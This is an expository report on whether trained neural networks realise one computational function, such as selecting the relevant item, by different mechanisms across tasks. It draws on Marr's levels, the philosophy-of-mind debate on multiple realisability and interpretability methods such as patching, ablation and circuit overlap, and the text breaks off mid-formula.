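# Multiple realisability of computational functions across tasks in trained neural networks

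## What do function, algorithm and mechanism mean in a trained network?

Multiple realisability means that different kinds of mechanism can carry out the same function. Philosophers of mind took up the idea in the 1960s while arguing about whether pain could be the same physical state in a human and an octopus. It has since become a practical question about artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. Training adjusts a network's weights, often billions of numbers, until its outputs are good, so nobody writes the steps it follows by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure the trained network follows and which of its parts carry it out.

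A language model receives the list "scarf, peach, bus, drum", followed by an instruction to find the fruit, and answers "peach". Later the same model receives a text about a table with a red pen, a blue cup and a green hat on it, is asked the colour of the cup, and answers "blue". Both tasks require selection, in that a few words have to affect the output and the others must not. The model might use the same machinery for both tasks, or training might have produced one device for lists and another for coloured objects. The answers alone cannot show which, because either arrangement would give "peach" and "blue". It is also unclear whether "the same" refers to the job, the procedure or the parts.

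### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for keeping job, procedure and parts separate comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) explains it with a supermarket cash register. The register does addition, and Marr also wanted to explain why it adds rather than multiplies. His explanation is that addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying an item and then returning it should leave a total of zero. The total should also stay the same if the goods reach the cashier in a different order or are split into two piles and paid for separately. Together, these conditions define addition. What the register computes and why it does so both belong to the computational level, and they are the same whatever numerals the register uses.

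The algorithmic level describes how the function is computed. To add numbers, a designer has to choose a representation for them and a procedure that works on it. With Arabic numerals, one procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. Binary numerals would also work, with a different procedure. The choice matters because each representation makes some facts easier to see than others. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two.

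The implementational level is the physical device. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the transistors in a cash register. Marr's more extreme example is a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for noughts and crosses.

Function, algorithm and mechanism correspond to these levels. A function is what a process achieves, described without saying how. An algorithm is the sequence of steps and representations that carries out the function. A mechanism is the interacting parts of a particular network that carry out the algorithm. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, caution that Marr's levels are three analyses of one system, not a ranking of things by size. They also explain why the middle level is needed. For example,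 two elements that inhibit each other can form a switch that stays on or off, and that pattern of organisation explains the switch, whatever the two elements are.

Researchers have applied the scheme to neural networks in two different ways. One describes how the network was made. In analyses described by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the computational level is the training objective, the algorithmic level is the architecture and learning procedure, and the implementational level is software and chips. The other describes what the network learned to do, which Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that the first leaves open. They argue that without interpreting the network's internals, one can only say trivial things about the trained network, such as that its representations are vectors and its algorithm is the whole chain of arithmetic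 from input to output. A more informative description of the algorithm has to be discovered by studying the trained network.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use subject-verb agreement to illustrate what a discovery at each level might look like. A claim about function is that the model completes sentences grammatically. A claim about the algorithm is that the model first locates the subject, then determines whether it is singular or plural, then picks the verb form. A claim about mechanism is that particular neurons encode the subject's number. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a good test score supports only the claim about function.

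The fruit example comes from *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), a study of list tasks in the open-weight language model Llama-70B. The paper explicitly uses Marr's scheme and takes the names of its algorithmic steps from programming: map (bring to mind what each item is), filter (keep the items that meet the condition) and reduce (turn what is left into an answer of the required form).

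| Level | Cash register | "Find the fruit" |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Add up the prices | Select the items that meet a condition |
| Algorithmic | Add digits from the right and carry | Map, filter, reduce |
| Implementational | Transistors | Attention heads and other components |

*Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) points out that the primitive steps of an algorithm can be implemented by another layer of software, as when a program runs on a simulated machine inside a real one. In the same way, attention heads count as the implementation when we want to explain how a network selects, even though they are themselves arithmetic running on a chip.

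McClamrock's larger point, which bears directly on selection, is that complex systems have many nested levels of organisation, and that Marr's three levels are best understood as three kinds of question one can ask about any of them. For example, the programming language Lisp has an instruction that returns the first item of a list, and in a particular program that instruction may amount to "get the name of the student with the highest mark". The same instruction can be viewed as one step in a procedure or as a result that a lower-level procedure achieves.

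Selection moves between levels in this way. In "find the fruit", selection is the whole task. In the task with coloured objects, the network must name a colour, and one way to do that is to select the cup and then read off its colour, which makes selection a step in an algorithm. Selection is also a step in counting the fruits in a list. Sharma and colleagues describe selection at both levels, as the problem the network solves and, under the name "filter", as the middle step of the solution. These descriptions are compatible, but they affect what one should compare. The mechanisms that produce "peach" and "blue" could differ a good deal in how they recall facts and phrase answers, and still share the part that selects. Comparing the two tasks as wholes would mix these parts together.

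### Multiple realisability and its three scopes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the classic version of the thesis, that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind, such as pain. Hilary Putnam used it in 1967 against the view that each mental kind is identical to one kind of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that they looked very unlikely to share a single "physical-chemical kind".

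Multiple realisability applies to more than minds. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's general form, a theory at one of Marr's levels can have more than one realisation at the level below. For example, choosing the option with the highest expected value is a function. One algorithm computes every expected value and compares them, another imagines a few possible outcomes for each option and averages them, and a third takes the option that has the highest value in the most likely case. Neurons or silicon could run any of the three. The third will sometimes choose a different option from the first, so whether it carries out the same function depends on how much error one is willing to overlook. McClamrock's example is that an adding machine that goes wrong only at astronomically large numbers is still an adding machine, while one that goes wrong above 7 probably is not.

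The relation has a compact mathematical statement in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). Let $S_{impl}$ be the set of possible states of the parts, $S_{alg}$ the set of algorithmic states and $S_{comp}$ the set of computational ones. Two maps link them:

$$g: S_{impl} \rightarrow S_{alg}, \qquad h: S_{alg} \rightarrow S_{comp}$$

Both are many-to-one because a coarser description discards detail. Several states of the parts count as the same algorithmic state, and several algorithmic states count as the same function. Multiple realisability follows from this loss of detail, with no further metaphysics. This guarantees that different mechanisms *could* carry out selection, but not that a particular trained network contains two of them. Philosophers therefore distinguish multiple realisability from multiple realisation, its actual occurrence, and they dispute how different two mechanisms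 must be to count as different in kind.

The function can also be misidentified. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, stress that the same behaviour can come from different underlying capacities. A network that tells animals from objects in photographs may have an abstract representation of animals, or it may rely on the backgrounds that tend to appear with them. Two mechanisms that differ in this way realise different functions, even though their outputs agree on the test images.

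Claims about multiple realisation also differ in scope, and arguments often shift from one scope to another. Putnam's octopus example concerns different systems that do the same thing. The counterpart in interpretability is comparing separately trained networks on one task. This comparison is associated with the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that similar features and circuits appear across models. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, list several findings in its favour, including heads in different model families that all compute successors, such as Tuesday from Monday.

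The fruit and the cup raise a different question, which is whether a single network reuses the same components for different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) addresses this question, which is the main subject of the rest of this report.

Finally, a single network might do a single task in different ways on different inputs, as Sharma and colleagues found in Llama-70B. When the question comes after the list, the model mostly leaves testing the items until the end of the prompt, when the condition is known. When the question comes first, it relies more on a second method, in which each item's representation comes to encode whether the item fits the condition. Sharma and colleagues call the two methods lazy and eager, after two styles of evaluation in programming. In 1993, the philosopher Terence Horgan suggested similarly that the same mental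 state might have radically different realisations even in one person's nervous system at a single moment.

An answer in one scope does not carry over to the others. Two networks might each use a single mechanism for selection on every task, but a different mechanism in each network. Comparing the networks would then show multiple realisation, while comparing tasks within either network would not. Or every network might converge on the same two mechanisms, one for lists and one for colours, in which case only the comparison between tasks would show it. Variation across inputs can also be mistaken for variation across tasks. If a researcher's list prompts put the question last and the colour prompts put it first, the two tasks may appear to use different mechanisms when the difference is due only to the position of the question.

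### The parts of a network

Most language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of them that interpretability researchers now tend to use. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors; Llama-70B has 80. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP block, and each of these adds its output to the vector that was already there:

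$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + m^{\ell} + \sum_j a^{\ell j}$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the vector at a given token after layer $\ell$, $m^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the MLP block and $a^{\ell j}$ that of head $j$. The running total is called the residual stream. It does no processing itself. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a head in layer 10 can affect an MLP block in layer 50 without a direct connection between them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

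Heads move information between tokens. For each token a head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query $q_t$ at the current token $t$ with the key $k_i$ at each token $i$ up to that point, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ti} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The head's output at $t$ is a sum of the values, in these proportions, after one more linear transformation. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. Elhage and colleagues draw attention to a division of labour here that matters for selection. Queries and keys determine *where* information comes from; values and the output transformation determine *what* moves. A head can therefore pick out the right item by its query and key alone, whatever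 it then does with the item.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token separately. It consists of one or more layers of simple units called neurons, and usually has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Much of the research on factual recall locates a model's stored associations in these blocks, so they are a plausible place for the step that retrieves "fruit" at the word "peach".

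A recurrent network is built differently. It receives its input one moment at a time and keeps a single internal state, which it updates by the same rule at every step:

$$s_t = f(W s_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

with $x_t$ the current input, $W$, $U$ and $b$ the learned weights, and $f$ a fixed nonlinear function. It has no heads with which to look back at earlier inputs, so anything it will need later has to survive in the state. Neuroscientists like these networks because they can train them on the tasks they give to animals. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines networks trained on 11 such tasks, from simple decisions about a stimulus to tasks in which the context determines which input counts. It also shows that the choice of component is not a formality. In networks with one common form of $f$, the hyperbolic tangent, most single units contributed about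 equally to both of the tasks under comparison. When the authors analysed combinations of units, the same networks separated the two tasks clearly.

### Ablation, patching and circuits

Researchers can test what a component does by ablating it, which means switching it off and seeing what the network does worse. Later layers still need a vector from the component, so researchers replace its output with zeros, its average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. Makou and colleagues caution that the choice of replacement can alter which components appear to matter, even for the same model and task.

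Activation patching is more precise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some of a network's internal activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. Other names for it include causal tracing, interchange intervention and "resample ablation", so the border with ablation is not sharp. The procedure takes three runs, which the fruit list illustrates.

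In the source run, the model receives the list "scarf, peach, bus, drum" and has to find the fruit. The researcher saves one head's query at the final token. In the destination run, the model receives another list, "lamp, truck, plum, sock", and has to find the vehicle, and the head attends to "truck". The patched run repeats the destination prompt but replaces the head's query with the saved one. With prompts like these, Sharma and colleagues found heads in the middle layers of Llama-70B whose attention then moves to the fruit in the new list, here "plum".

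The result is informative because "plum" was not the right answer to either prompt. If the saved query had carried the word "peach" or an instruction to take the second item, we would not expect the head to select the third item of a list without a peach in it. The query must carry something closer to the condition "is a fruit". The textbook example that *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses to introduce the method does not narrow down what the activation carries in this way. It tests whether an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "The Colosseum is in" from "Rome" to "Paris". If it does, the component matters, but the output would be "Paris" whether the activation carried the identity of the landmark or the name of the city.

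The size of the effect also needs a measure. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, $LD = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$, scaled so that 0 means no change from the unpatched Colosseum run and 1 means full recovery of the behaviour in the Eiffel Tower run:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}{LD_{\text{Eiffel}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

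They prefer it to the plain probability of "Paris" partly because it detects components that work against the right answer. They also found that results depend on how one spoils the prompt. Some researchers add random noise to the subject's vectors instead of swapping one landmark for another. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model, adding noise gave a peak effect of the MLP layers on factual recall two to five times as high as swapping did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in ordinary use, and they advise swapping.

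Patching a corrupted activation into an intact run tests whether the component is necessary, and restoring an intact activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Sharma and colleagues report that patching one filter head is often too weak to change the model's answer, because other heads still carry the original condition and backup mechanisms may cancel the intervention. They had to patch a set of heads together. An unchanged output is therefore not enough to support the conclusion, drawn in *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

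Researchers repeat such tests across a network to find a circuit, a small subset of components and connections that accounts for the network's behaviour on a task. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and two are connected when one takes as input what the other has added to the residual stream. Makou and colleagues use the term operationally, for whatever sparse subset recovers a substantial share of the full model's performance. The circuit therefore depends on how the researcher divided up the network, removed connections and scored the result. ACDC, a widely used automated method, starts with all the connections and repeatedly deletes those whose removal changes the output least.

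A circuit in this sense is less than a mechanism. Vilas and colleagues criticise many studies for locating the parts without establishing what each part does or in what order. A head might belong to both the circuit for the fruit and the circuit for the cup but do something different in each. In McClamrock's example, the same valve in a carburettor is a choke above the fuel jets and a throttle below them. Vilas and colleagues give factual recall as a cautionary case. Researchers had traced facts in a GPT model to the MLP blocks of its middle layers, but finding a fact there did not guarantee that intervening on those blocks would rewrite it.

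## When do two mechanisms count as different?

Any two mechanisms differ in some respect. Suppose a researcher knows exactly how a language model finds the fruit in a list and how it finds the cup among coloured objects, and the two tasks use different attention heads, in different layers and with different weights. Whether selecting an item is therefore multiply realised depends on which differences count. Philosophers of mind have debated the same question about brains since the 1960s.

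### Hungry octopuses and bad money

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a reprint of the 1967 paper, treats "Is pain a brain state?" as an empirical question, like the question whether temperature is the mean kinetic energy of molecules. Putnam's own hypothesis is that pain is a functional state. To make this precise, he describes an organism by a table. For every combination of an internal state $s$ and a sensory input $i$, the table gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and of each output $o$:

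$$P(s' \mid s, i), \qquad P(o \mid s, i)$$

The table specifies only these probabilities about a state. Two creatures can therefore share a functional state whatever their bodies are made of, as long as the same table describes both.

Someone who thinks that pain is a brain state must find one physical-chemical state that every animal in pain shares, octopuses included, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. Putnam admits that such a state might exist, because octopuses and mammals evolved eyes of nearly the same structure from different kinds of cells, and evolution may have converged on a single state for pain as well. But the brain-state theory covers every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute it, and Putnam thinks that hunger in mammals and octopuses is very probably one. He dismisses as ad hoc any attempt to save the theory by defining "the mammal's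 state or the octopus's state" as a single physical state.

Putnam is predicting what physiologists would find, and he offers no data on hunger in octopuses. But his reason for the prediction also applies to networks. We call an animal hungry because of how it behaves, and similar behaviour is much weaker evidence for similar physical details than for similar functional organisation. Likewise, a model's correct answers are weak evidence about its attention heads.

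Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, turned the point into an argument about the sciences in general. Take a law of some higher-level science, that events of kind $S_1$ bring about events of kind $S_2$. On the standard view, the law reduces to physics if each of its terms corresponds to a physical kind and a physical law links the two:

$$S_1 \rightarrow S_2, \qquad S_1 \leftrightarrow P_1, \quad S_2 \leftrightarrow P_2, \qquad P_1 \rightarrow P_2$$

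Fodor's example is Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but some people pay with strings of shell beads, some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all payments would be a long list joined by "or":

$$S_1 \leftrightarrow P_1 \lor P_1' \lor P_1'' \lor \dots$$

Such a list seems unlikely to appear in any law of physics. Fodor concludes that economics can have its own laws even though every event it describes is physical, and he expects the same of psychology. By the same reasoning, selection in a network need not correspond to one kind of arithmetic, even though every act of selection is arithmetic. Fodor also thinks it possible that a nervous system typically reaches one psychological end "by a wide variety of neurological means". This is closer to the case of one network performing many tasks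 than Putnam's comparison between species is.

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, give reasons to expect that different physical structures can realise the same psychological state. They cite the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley's doctrine that many different brain structures can serve the same function, and the fact that right-handed people who suffer brain damage early in life may come to process language in the right hemisphere. They also argue that evolution might give distant species similar psychologies despite different physiologies, as it does with body shape. Finally, for any correlation between mind and brain in an organism, they think engineers could probably build a machine that has the same psychology but lacks that correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards variation within one system over time as more radical than variation between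 systems, because every individual might then need its own list of realisers.

Block and Fodor also have a better argument than Putnam's against the list of physical states joined by "or". Suppose the same physical state realises hunger at one time and thirst at another. It then belongs on both the list for hunger and the list for thirst. But each state on a list has to suffice by itself, so an animal in that state would always be both hungry and thirsty. A list of "the heads that perform selection" has the same problem if one head performs different functions in different tasks.

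### The grain objection

The argument so far assumes that an octopus and a person can be in the same state of hunger. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, object that the states are the same only if hunger is described very coarsely, as whatever makes an animal look for food. People and octopuses look for different food in different ways. Philosophers ignored these psychological differences but took every physiological difference seriously. Almost anything looks multiply realised if its function is described coarsely and its mechanism finely. Bechtel and Mundale argue that most of the mismatch disappears when both are described at the same level of detail, because the two animals share a kind of hunger and a kind of brain activity under a coarse description and share neither under a fine one.

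Their evidence comes from how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Korbinian Brodmann, whose map of 47 areas in the human brain is still in use, studied 55 species and gave the same number to areas he considered equivalent in different animals. Much of what neuroscientists believe about human vision comes from studies of macaques. Such research would make little sense if every physical difference between two brains were a difference in kind.

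Claims about neural networks are open to the same objection. "The network selects the relevant information in both tasks" describes the function very coarsely, while "one head in layer 35 does it here and another in layer 40 does it there" describes the mechanisms very finely. Described more finely, the functions might be "finds the items of a named category" and "finds the object with a given name". These are two different functions, so it would not be surprising if they had different mechanisms.

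It is less clear how to match the grain of a function to the grain of a mechanism. We can easily rank psychological properties from coarse to fine (vision, colour vision, trichromatic vision), but The Brains Blog's *What is “the grain problem”?* raises the question of what the corresponding steps would be for biological tissue. The same problem arises for neural networks. An MLP block is bigger than a neuron, but that does not make it the right match for the function "select the items that meet a condition". There is also a danger that critics will rule out multiple realisation by definition, by describing the function more finely every time two mechanisms differ.

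McGrath and Russin (2024) point out in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that artificial networks make the coarse description of brains even harder to defend. A person and a network could share a "brain state" only if we defined the prefrontal cortex, for example, as whatever carries out executive function. But then the prefrontal cortex would itself be multiply realised, in tissue and in silicon, so the same problem would recur one level down.

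McGrath and Russin also reject an assumption they find on both sides of the debate, that if the mind is multiply realised, studying the brain does little to help us understand it. Someone who did not know the rules of chess could learn something from seeing that the pieces in the front row all look alike, even though people can also play chess with coconuts. So even if a network selects in several ways, studying one of them in detail may teach us something about selection in general.

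### Differences that matter

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro proposed a stricter criterion in *Multiple Realizations* (2000). Two things realise a function in different ways only if they differ in the properties that contribute to performing it. A steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one do not count as different realisations, because both metals are rigid enough to do the job. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one do, since the first levers the cork out against the rim of the bottle and the second raises it with a pair of toothed arms. The criterion still depends on the grain of description, however, because someone could argue that the waiter's and winged corkscrews work in the same way, by driving a screw into the cork and pulling.

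Thomas Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), developed the idea into a test with four conditions. The two things must belong to the same kind in one classification (both remove corks) and to different kinds in another (levers and toothed racks). The features that separate them in the second classification must be among those that make them the same in the first, so the levers and racks must be part of how each device removes corks. Finally, the difference must be more than ordinary variation in how things perform the function. If one corkscrew needs less effort because its lever is longer, the mechanical difference only explains a difference in performance.

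Some famous examples do badly on such a test. When experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, the animals could still see to some extent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics reply that these ferrets see much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. If so, the rewired cortex does not perform quite the same function as normal visual cortex, and its mechanism is not so different.

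With attention heads the criterion is easier to apply, because we know their arithmetic exactly. Queries and keys affect a head's attention only through their dot products, $q_t \cdot k_i$. Now take any rotation matrix $R$ and multiply the head's query weights and key weights by it. Every query and key changes, but the dot product does not:

$$(Rq_t)\cdot(Rk_i) = q_t^\top R^\top R\, k_i = q_t \cdot k_i$$

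This holds because $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix for every rotation. The new head may share no query or key weights with the old one, yet on any input it attends to the same tokens with the same strength. If its other weights are unchanged, its output is the same too. Like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, the two heads do not count as different by Shapiro's criterion, though a researcher who compared them weight by weight would conclude that they do.

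Suppose instead that one head attends to the fruit and raises its logit, while another attends to everything else and lowers those logits. Both leave "peach" with the highest logit, but they do so in different ways, so they would count as different kinds.

Harder cases lie in between. One head might match items to a category, and another might match objects to a name. Both compare queries with keys and copy what they find, but at that level of detail nearly all attention heads are of one kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that the best division depends on whether one wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Bechtel and Mundale likewise held that whether two things count as the same always depends on the purpose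 of the comparison. If the two heads fail on different sorts of input, they differ in kind for someone who wants to predict errors, but they may not for someone who only wants to know whether the network copies information from the right place. Networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face, are a well-known case where the level of detail determines whether researchers count one algorithm or several.

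### If multiple realisability is trivial

The rotated head also supports a deflationary view of the debate. An attention head can be rotated in infinitely many ways without changing its behaviour, so it has infinitely many possible variants. If multiple realisability follows merely from discarding such detail, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* claims, then we can establish it without comparing species as different as humans and octopuses, and it is hardly a discovery about selection.

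Even then, it remains an empirical question whether a particular coarse description fits a particular network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a condition. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler model that is supposed to describe it. One map, $\tau$, translates states of the network into states of the model, and another, $\omega$, translates interventions. For every intervention $i$ in a chosen set, it must hold that

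$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the model.

One example is a circuit that checks whether two binary inputs match, does the same for another two, and then compares the answers. In a small neural network that implements it, two hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Their values are equal exactly when the inputs match, so the pair of units corresponds to the circuit's variable for "the first two match". The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean "no match", which is multiple realisability in a trivial sense. However, overwriting the pair changes the output as the circuit predicts, and this is a substantive fact. The choice of map from the network's states to the circuit's variables also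 matters, because without restrictions on it almost any system would implement almost any computation.

Triviality also leaves open how many kinds of mechanism training has actually produced, and whether their differences affect anything else, such as which inputs cause errors or what stops working after an ablation.

### Shared, copied or different in kind

Two tasks can share one mechanism, use separate copies of the same mechanism, or use different mechanisms. In *Duplications and domain-generality* (2019), the psychologist Ansgar Endress illustrates this with a company that owns a motorcycle factory and a piano factory, both of which need cleaning. He calls a mental mechanism domain-general if it resembles cleaners whom the company sends to every factory. He calls it "domain-bound" if each factory has its own cleaners, who work in the same way. The factories might also clean differently,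 one with mops and the other with vacuum cleaners.

| Arrangement | In the factories | In a network that filters lists and coloured objects | Multiple realisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | The same cleaners visit both | The same heads select in both tasks | No |
| Copies | Each has its own cleaners, all with mops | Different heads perform the same operation | No, by Shapiro's criterion |
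| Different kinds | One uses mops, the other vacuum cleaners | Selection works by different operations | Yes |

Endress's main example is the ability to notice repetition. Seven-month-old infants who have heard "ledidi" and "wijeje" recognise the same pattern in "bapopo", and bees can detect repeated colours and smells, so the ability is clearly not specific to language. But it has odd gaps. Adults learned patterns of repeated vowels but not the same patterns with consonants. They also failed to notice that sequences such as "town, leg, choose" go noun, noun, verb, although they could sort the words into nouns and verbs almost perfectly and had no trouble with patterns of animals and clothes. A single general detector should work on any categories that people can recognise. Endress suggests that evolution instead duplicated a simple detector, leaving copies in some domains but not others.

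This evidence is indirect. Endress acknowledges that nobody knows how neurons implement these mechanisms, and that a shared mechanism connected to only some domains could also produce gaps. Trained neural networks are easier to examine. If two tasks rely on separate copies of a mechanism, ablating one copy should impair performance on one task but not the other. But mechanisms of different kinds would give the same result, so finding that two tasks use different attention heads rules out only a fully shared mechanism. Researchers have to find out what the heads do to tell whether they are copies of one mechanism or mechanisms of different kinds.

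Copies of a mechanism do not count as multiple realisation, but they matter in practice. Disabling the heads that select items in lists would not remove the ability altogether, because the copy for coloured objects would remain intact.

### Is selection a single function?

Multiple realisation also requires one function for the mechanisms to share. The closest parallel in psychology is attention, which Taylor (2023), in *Attention as a patchwork concept*, argues is a family of related concepts suited to different experiments. (This is attention in people and animals, which has little in common with a transformer's attention heads besides the name.) Taylor compares it with hardness. To measure the hardness of a metal, materials scientists press on it with a known force and see how deep a dent remains, which measures the stress at which the metal deforms permanently. Rubber springs back, so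 this test would rate it harder than steel. For rubber they use a different instrument, which measures elasticity, so "hardness" now covers both properties.

The term "attention" has spread in a similar way. Psychologists cue adults to part of a screen and conclude that the adults were attending to it if they respond faster to what appears there. Infants cannot follow the instructions, so psychologists usually judge their attention by where they look. An adult who stares at the centre of the screen but responds faster to a cued shape at the edge is attending to the shape by the reaction-time criterion but not by the gaze criterion.

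Taylor thinks some apparently empirical disputes come partly from such differences. In some experiments, people responded faster to cued stimuli that they sincerely denied seeing. The experimenters took this to show attention without awareness. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who defines attention as availability to working memory, denies that these people were attending. Several psychologists would like to abandon the concept of attention. Taylor would keep it because it gives researchers general guidance on how to produce or prevent attention in experiments.

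The term "selection" could also cover several different functions in networks. Researchers may say that a network has selected the fruit when an attention head attends to it, when its logit exceeds the others, or when the residual stream no longer carries information about the remaining items. A network can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. If researchers use one criterion for lists and another for coloured objects, they may find two mechanisms only because they measured two different functions.

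A claim that a network realises selection in several ways across tasks therefore needs to specify:

- the function, with a criterion for its presence that is the same in every task;
- the grain of that function, for example "selects relevant information" or "finds the items of a named category";
- the kind of mechanism under comparison, such as single heads, groups of heads or whole sequences of operations, and how finely the researcher describes it;
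- the difference between the mechanisms, and why it matters to how they select, given that different weights or layers are not enough.

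## How can one test whether two tasks share a mechanism?

Suppose one selection criterion applies to both lists and coloured objects, and a researcher wants to know whether a network uses the same mechanism for both. The simplest test counts shared components. More demanding tests move an internal state from one task into the other, and a positive result from them leaves fewer alternative explanations.

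### Circuit overlap

The quickest test is to find a circuit for each task and count the components they have in common. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. For two circuits $A$ and $B$,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is 1 if the circuits are identical and 0 if they share nothing.

As an invented example, take a network with 400 attention heads. A researcher finds a circuit of 20 heads for lists and another of 20 heads for coloured objects, and 12 heads belong to both. Together the circuits contain 28 different heads, so the index is 12/28, or 0.43. Two random sets of 20 heads would share only $20 \times 20/400 = 1$ head on average. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, give the probability that two random circuits share exactly $k$ components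 in a network of $N$:

$$p(k) = \frac{\binom{|B|}{k}\binom{N-|B|}{|A|-k}}{\binom{N}{|A|}}$$

In the example, the probability of sharing 12 or more heads is about one in two trillion.

This rules out coincidence, but random draws are a weak standard of comparison. If every task relied on the same ten heads, perhaps to recognise words, both circuits would contain those ten. They would then share 10.3 heads on average even if their other heads were random, so an overlap of 12 would not be surprising.

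The index also depends on the circuits' sizes. If a 20-head circuit for lists lay entirely inside a 100-head circuit for colours, the index would be only 0.2. Hanna and colleagues therefore also calculate recall, the share of one circuit's components that the other contains. In this example, recall would be 100% for the list circuit and 20% for the colour circuit.

Another weakness is that overlap counts all components equally. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) found that the connection from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections between components. One discovery method gave this connection too little weight on subject-verb agreement, and its circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour until they included 1,000 connections. Two circuits could therefore share nearly all their connections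 but differ in the most important one.

### Cross-task ablation

A researcher can also ablate the circuit for one task and see what happens to the other. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write the damage to task $A$ from removing the circuit for task $B$ as

$$\Delta_A^B = \mathrm{acc}_A(\text{intact network}) - \mathrm{acc}_A(\text{network without } B\text{'s circuit})$$

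where $\mathrm{acc}_A$ is accuracy on task $A$. If lists and coloured objects share most of their machinery, removing the colour circuit should damage performance on lists almost as much as removing the list circuit does.

Removing components that every task needs would have the same effect, so the researcher has to include unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani's specificity gap is the damage from a task's own circuit minus the mean damage from the circuits of the other tasks in a set $T$:

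$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that a task depends no more on its own circuit than on the other tasks' circuits, on average. The average can hide a relationship between two particular tasks, so the individual values of $\Delta_A^B$ also matter. If selection tasks share a mechanism, performance on one of them should fall a lot when the circuit of another selection task is ablated, and only a little when the circuit of a task without selection is ablated.

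Ablating any 20 heads might do some harm, so Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of components from outside it that has the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. They also divide each pair of circuits into the components they share and those found in only one circuit, and ablate each group separately. In the invented network, this would mean separately removing the 12 shared heads, the eight found only in the list circuit, and the eight found only in the colour circuit.

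Even a clear result shows only that both tasks need the same components. Cutting off a building's electricity stops both the lift and the coffee machine, even though they work differently.

### Cross-task faithfulness

Instead of removing a circuit, a researcher can keep it and disable everything else. To test whether the list circuit can name the colour of the cup, the researcher runs the network on that question but replaces the activations outside the circuit with ones from a corrupted prompt, such as one that asks about the hat. The score is

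$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

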